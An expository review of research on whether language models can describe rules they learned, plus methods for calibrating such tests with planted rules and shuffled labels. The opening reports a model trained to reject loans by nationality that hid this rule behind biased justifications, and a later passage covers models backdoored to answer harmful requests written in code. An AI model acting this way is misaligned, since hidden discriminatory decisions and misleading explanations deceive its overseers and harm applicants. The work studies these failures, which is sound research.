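*Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary report from 2025, describes a model that learned a simple rule and never gave it as a reason. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, read loan applications and wrote an analysis followed by a recommendation. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for approving every Canadian applicant and rejecting every American. After about 150 training steps, it followed this rule on 99.5% of 2,000 new applications.

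The model mentioned nationality in 44% of its written analyses, almost the same as before training, and usually only when repeating the applicant's details. In one pair of applications, identical except for nationality, expenses exceeded income by $1,090. The model called the deficit a minor concern for the Canadian applicant but described a high risk of default for the American.

The researchers took 1,200 analyses that didn't mention nationality, then changed the nationality in each application and kept the analysis the same. About 85% of recommendations didn't change. In most cases, nationality apparently affected the model's analysis, which then determined the recommendation.

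The prompt may have contributed to the result. It asked the model to assess whether the applicant would repay the loan, and chat models learn to avoid giving nationality as a reason for such decisions. When the rewarded rule concerned income and expenses, the model stated it more often. Training can reinforce only what a model sometimes writes, so if the model never gives nationality as a reason, that explanation can't be rewarded. The experiment shows that the model failed to volunteer the rule, but it can't show whether the model could state it, because the researchers never asked directly which rule it had learned.

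In 2026, another group asked models directly to state the rules they had learned. The group trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b to solve tasks in a single forward pass, or one run through the network with no written reasoning. The tasks included sorting numbers and playing a new board game, Hot Square Capture, in which a piece on a four-by-four board can capture only when it moves from certain squares.

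Both models could usually explain that they had sorted the numbers in increasing order. Their play in Hot Square Capture also improved, but they couldn't state its rules and gave false ones, such as that the square between the two pieces had to be "hot". Letting the models write out their reasoning during reinforcement learning didn't fix this. They learned to play, but Llama still described incorrect rules and gpt-oss-20b still answered that it didn't know the game.

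The sorting result is weaker evidence than it looks because increasing order is the obvious guess. The researchers found the same problem clearly in a task where models had to look up two numbers and add them. The trained models often stated the addition rule correctly, but they had guessed it about as often before training. Any test with a toy rule therefore needs a baseline from the untrained model. If the untrained model answers "contains 'the'" 30% of the time, a rate of 35% after fine-tuning is very little evidence that training taught the model to state the rule.

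The failures may have other causes too. Both models learned the tasks narrowly, and long training on chess, a third task, damaged their ability to explain anything about chess. Fine-tuning on labels could have damaged GPT-3 in the same way.

### What separates the successes from the failures

The successful cases mostly involve behaviour with a familiar name, or questions that already contain much of the answer:

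| Learned behaviour | Help available when the model answered | Did it describe the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | Question about risk or choices | Yes, consistently |
| Weighing attributes by random numbers | Names of the attributes | Yes, accurately |
| Sorting numbers | An obvious guess | Usually |
| Spelling HELLO | A greeting or its own first lines | Sometimes |
| Spelling a less common word | None known | No reported success |
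| Playing Hot Square Capture | Only the name of the game | No |

"Risk-seeking" is a common description of people, and text about risk-seeking people connects their choices with words such as "bold". A model that learns to make such choices can use this connection to describe what it learned. No similar description exists for the capture rule in a made-up game. In the experiment with random weights, the rule was unusual, but the model only had to give a number for each attribute. It did not have to find the attributes or invent a description.

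If this explanation is right, toy rules should be harder for a model to state than behaviours that have a familiar name and affect its answers just as much. After fine-tuning, "uses the first person" might be easy to describe and "has an even number of letters" hard, even if the model had learned both perfectly. The cases in the table can't confirm this, because they also differ in model size, training method and the way the researchers asked. An experimenter could test it by teaching one model several rules to equal accuracy, then comparing its statements of the rules with its guesses from before training.

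A model that fails to state a rule may still have the information. Loo and colleagues point out that people, too, learn rules they can't put into words. Training models to describe themselves can sometimes bring out more of what they have learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model, each to have a known behaviour, such as always choosing the cheapest home. They then trained one shared adapter that made each copy describe its own behaviour when asked.

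They tested this method on copies of Qwen3 models with behaviours the adapter had not been trained on. Without the adapter, models of every size described their behaviour correctly less than 10% of the time. With it, accuracy was 38% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 77% for one with 14 billion. Sherburn and colleagues had trained GPT-3 on explanations of only nine rules at a time. The greater variety of behaviours used here, along with differences between the models, may explain part of the improvement over their results.

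The adapter had more trouble with details of form. Shenoy and colleagues applied it to nine models that answered harmful requests only when the requests were written in code. It often reported that a model would comply with harmful requests but never mentioned the code. The researchers suggest this was because the names of the codes had appeared only in users' messages during training, and the models never had to produce those messages. A toy rule about the word "the" in the input might cause the same difficulty, since a model that learns to answer 0 or 1 never has to write that word.

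## Using toy rules to calibrate other measurements

Suppose a model sees jokes labelled for "comic voice" and can't work out what the labels stand for. The concept may be too vague to put into words, the model may not understand it, or the method may be too weak to recover any concept. To narrow this down, a researcher can label the same jokes by a planted rule, such as "contains a question mark", and run the method again. The score on this rule shows roughly how well the method can do. The researcher can also shuffle the labels and see what the method produces when there is nothing to find.

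The same score for "comic voice" can mean very different things depending on this ceiling and floor. On a made-up scale from 0 to 1:

| "Comic voice" | Planted rule | Shuffled labels | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | The method recovered nearly as much as it can |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.05 | The method recovered part of the concept |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.48 | The method recovered almost nothing |

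### Random labels and planted signals

Random labels have a longer history with linear probes. A flexible enough probe can learn almost any labels, so high accuracy may reveal little about the activations. Hewitt and Liang therefore introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. The measure is called selectivity:

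selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 95% on parts of speech and 85% on random labels has a selectivity of only 10 points, the difference between the two scores. Hewitt and Liang found that activations from ELMo, an early language model, gave about the same accuracy on parts of speech as a random baseline, but much higher selectivity.

The floor depends on the model being probed as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when a random model replaced the trained language model, because the trained model's activations had made even random labels easier to learn.

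A simpler control is to shuffle all the labels. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports that probes on 13 models sorted activations into three classes with 69% to 91% accuracy. After shuffling, accuracy averaged 33%, which is chance. This control rules out some faults in the procedure, but it can't detect a shortcut, because if a probe for code actually detects Spanish, shuffling the labels will reduce its accuracy to chance too.

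Researchers can test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut by shuffling the labels in a way that leaves the shortcut intact. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which internal states lead to success on a task. Such a probe might only be detecting a state's position in the model's reasoning, since some positions succeed more often than others. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate unchanged. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. Similarly, shuffling labels among sentences of equal length would test whether a probe for a toy rule about the past tense was relying on length.

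Planted signals can show what a method misses. *CleanScore* (2026) presents an audit that checks whether a model was trained on a benchmark's questions. The researchers first trained small models on data with planted questions. The audit clearly detected exact copies in one of two model families, but paraphrases in neither. So if it finds nothing in a real model, the training data may still have included paraphrased questions.

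### Passing a concept from one model to another

Spangher and colleagues used both kinds of control to study how well one language model can convey a concept to another. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A first model, the transmitter, labels texts under a prompt such as "does this joke end with a surprise?"
2. A second model, the receiver, sees 30 of the labelled texts without the prompt and writes a prompt that could have produced the labels.
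3. The transmitter labels new texts under the original prompt and again under the receiver's prompt.
4. The researchers measure how much the two sets of labels have in common.

The receiver's job is an established task. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022), Zhong, Snell and colleagues had GPT-3 describe how two sets of texts differed. On 54 tasks, a 13-billion-parameter version matched the human description 7% of the time, and their best system, built on a larger version, reached 76%. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) added planted differences. One set might be about sport and in English, and the other about art and in French. A system asked how the topics differ fails if it answers "is in English".

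Unlike the free-text test in ArticulateRules, step 4 doesn't require anyone to judge whether two descriptions mean the same thing. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one label reduces uncertainty about the other:

I = Σ p(a, b) × log₂[p(a, b) ÷ (p(a) × p(b))]

Here a is the label under the original prompt, b is the label under the receiver's prompt, and the sum covers all four combinations of "yes" and "no". Suppose the two prompts give these labels to 100 texts:

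| | Receiver's prompt: yes | Receiver's prompt: no |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt: yes | 40 | 10 |
| Original prompt: no | 10 | 40 |

If the labels were unrelated, each cell would hold about 25 texts. The mutual information is

2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4 ÷ 0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 0.542 − 0.264 = 0.278 bits

Perfect agreement on balanced labels would give 1 bit, while 80% agreement gives little more than a quarter of that. Mutual information is also zero when a prompt gives every text the same answer. If the original prompt gives "yes" to 10 texts in 100 and the receiver's prompt always gives "no", their answers match on 90% of the texts but share 0 bits.

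One drawback of mutual information is that a prompt that reverses every label also scores 1 bit. Spangher and colleagues checked for this and found that reversed labels contributed only 1.3% of the total mutual information.

The measured values were small. With Llama-3.3-70B in both roles, the average over 449 concepts was 0.043 bits, which corresponds to about 62% agreement on balanced labels. On its own, a value this low could mean either that the concepts are hard to convey or that the method is weak.

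### The planted rules and the two floors

Spangher and colleagues planted the same five rules in each of eight domains, such as humour, patents and peer review:

- The text is longer than the median for its domain.
- The text is shorter than the median for its domain.
- The text contains at least one question mark.
- The text contains at least one digit.
- The text contains a quotation mark.

The two length rules are almost exact opposites, so the five rules test only four features.

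Scores on these rules, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose with model size, from 0.51 at 1 billion parameters to 0.61 at 3 billion, 0.73 at 8 billion and about 0.80 at 14 billion and above. The paper's main text describes all models of up to 3 billion parameters as being at chance, but by these figures only the smallest was. If a model can't handle a rule about question marks, we can't conclude anything about "comic voice" from its failure on that label.

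The researchers used two floors for recovery. For one, they shuffled the labels on the receiver's examples. For the other, they gave the receiver the prompt template with no examples. They counted only recovery above the higher floor.

In one variant, the receiver passed on four labelled texts instead of writing a prompt. With Llama-3.3-70B, the four texts recovered 0.030 bits, compared with 0.043 for a written prompt. The same texts with shuffled labels recovered 0.025 bits, so only about 0.005 bits depended on the labels.

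Planted rules also exposed a fault in a simpler test the researchers had considered, in which the receiver picks the original concept from four options. Llama-3.1-8B picked correctly 47% of the time. When the researchers replaced the labels with those of a planted rule and kept the same options, the model still picked the original concept 45% of the time, although the labels were now unrelated to it. The model was choosing whichever option seemed plausible for the texts.

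Their main procedure didn't have this problem. With the planted rule's labels, recovery fell from 0.044 to 0.013 bits, and Spangher and colleagues take this as reassurance that an arbitrary surface rule won't produce a high score. The result also makes planted rules harder to use as a ceiling, because the receiver recovered less of a simple mechanical rule than of the vague concepts. The receiver wrote prompts about the subject matter instead of length or punctuation, much as models in the H-Test looked for meaning in texts sorted by form. A rule that is simple for a program is a good ceiling only if the receiver tries rules of that kind.

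### Comparing 1,270 concepts

In their largest comparison, Spangher and colleagues asked whether more capable models would eventually handle every concept. They measured the capability of 14 open models, with 1.2 to 73 billion parameters, using 240 additional judgements that a program can check. These covered presence, negation, thresholds, paraphrases and combinations of conditions.

For the six models that also appeared on a public leaderboard, the two rankings correlated at about 0.65. Most of the disagreement came from Gemma-2-27B, which performed at chance on combined conditions even though the smaller Gemma-2-9B did well on them. Without Gemma-2-27B, the correlation was 0.87.

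The researchers then plotted each concept's score against capability. This score was not mutual information. It measured how closely a model's labels matched the consensus of the other models, with a correction for inconsistent labelling. The ceiling in each domain was the average score of the planted rules for the three most capable models. The concepts fell into three groups:

- For 321 concepts, scores levelled off, and the level was not clearly below the planted rules. Many of these concern a short stretch of text, such as the set-up and punchline of a joke.
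- For 884 concepts, scores were still rising at the most capable models. Many concern the whole text, such as the coherence of a fictional world.
- For 65 concepts, scores levelled off clearly below the planted rules.

The ceiling varied a great deal between domains:

| Domain | Planted-rule ceiling | Concepts | Levelled off below the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 0.79 | 278 | 41 |
| Creative writing | 0.77 | 367 | 2 |
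| Peer review | 0.67 | 84 | 9 |
| News homepages | 0.65 | 132 | 13 |
| Press releases | 0.63 | 199 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.62 | 137 | 0 |
| Public comments on regulations | 0.58 | 66 | 0 |
| Patents | 0.36 | 7 | 0 |

All 65 concepts come from the four domains with the highest ceilings. A concept that levelled off at 0.70 with little uncertainty would count as limited in humour but not in mathematics, even if models agreed about it equally in both. The low ceiling for patents may partly reflect the length rules, because the researchers truncated 78% of the patents at 4,000 characters.

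### Whether the 65 concepts show a limit of language

The planted rules have one correct answer for every text, so any two competent models should agree on them. Two people who both understand a vague concept can still disagree about particular texts. If "comic voice" scores below the question-mark rule, that might therefore show only that it is less precise. A better ceiling for a vague concept would be another vague concept known to be communicable.

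Studies of human agreement offer something close to this. Spangher and colleagues found published studies for 37 of the 65 concepts, and people agreed moderately or well on 28 of those 37. They also found studies for 679 concepts in the other two groups, and people agreed poorly on 53% of those. If vagueness were holding the 65 back, people should agree less on them than on the other concepts. However, many of these studies measured something only loosely related to the concept, and the highest agreement came mostly from trained coders with a written codebook. A codebook describes a concept in words, so language and training together were enough for those coders.

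The mutual-information results are harder to reconcile with a limit of language. This measure directly tests whether one model can describe a concept to another, and the 65 concepts did about as well on it as 65 matched concepts from the other groups. With Llama-3.3-70B, the 65 averaged 0.076 bits and the matched concepts 0.078, both above the 0.043 for the full set of 449. With Qwen2.5-14B, the averages were 0.034 and 0.044. The 65 stand out because agreement between models on them stops improving as capability increases, but that agreement doesn't measure whether a model can put the concept into words.

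The researchers tested several simpler explanations for the levelling-off:

| Possible explanation | Result |
|---|---|
| Models label these concepts inconsistently | Consistency was 0.95, about the same as for other concepts |
| Weaker models dominate the consensus and hold down the scores of stronger ones | The three strongest models agreed with each other least on these concepts |
| Thirty examples are too few | Recovery fell from 0.042 bits with 30 examples to 0.027 with 90, and fell for matched concepts too |
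| Training after pretraining causes the limit | It added little on these concepts, and the models without it did no better overall |

They also tested GPT-5.6, which is far more capable than the 14 models. None of the 65 concepts rose above the planted-rule ceiling, but only one of the 65 matched concepts did, so the result may not confirm the limit.

On the planted rules, GPT-5.6 was more accurate than the best of the 14 models (0.93 against 0.86), but it agreed with the consensus less than the three most capable models did (0.58 against 0.67). Beyond a certain capability, a model can therefore get a lower agreement score because it is right where the others are wrong. Without known labels, the researchers could not have distinguished this from a real failure.

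Another check suggests that much of the apparent limit in humour may come from test jokes that lacked what the concept describes. The humour concepts had been tested on short jokes from Reddit, which can hardly show a persona or a running gag. When Spangher and colleagues switched to published humour pieces of 250 to 1,500 words, Qwen2.5-14B recovered 0.066 bits more on the limited concepts that could be compared, and 15 of the 17 improved. Matched concepts didn't improve. The counting argument, under which wrong rules rarely fit many examples, doesn't help if none of the available texts separates the concept from a similar one. The researchers haven't yet tested examples chosen to separate similar concepts.

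The count of 65 is also unstable. Two other ways of spacing the same models on the capability scale gave 12 and 273 limited concepts. When the researchers analysed the odd-numbered and even-numbered texts separately, only 15 of the 65 fell below the ceiling in both halves. They acknowledge they haven't ruled out the measuring method as a cause.

Spangher and colleagues conclude that any limits they found depend on the kinds of model they studied. One of the 65 concepts is parody and pastiche. In an earlier study, trained coders agreed closely on which television scenes contained parody, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.
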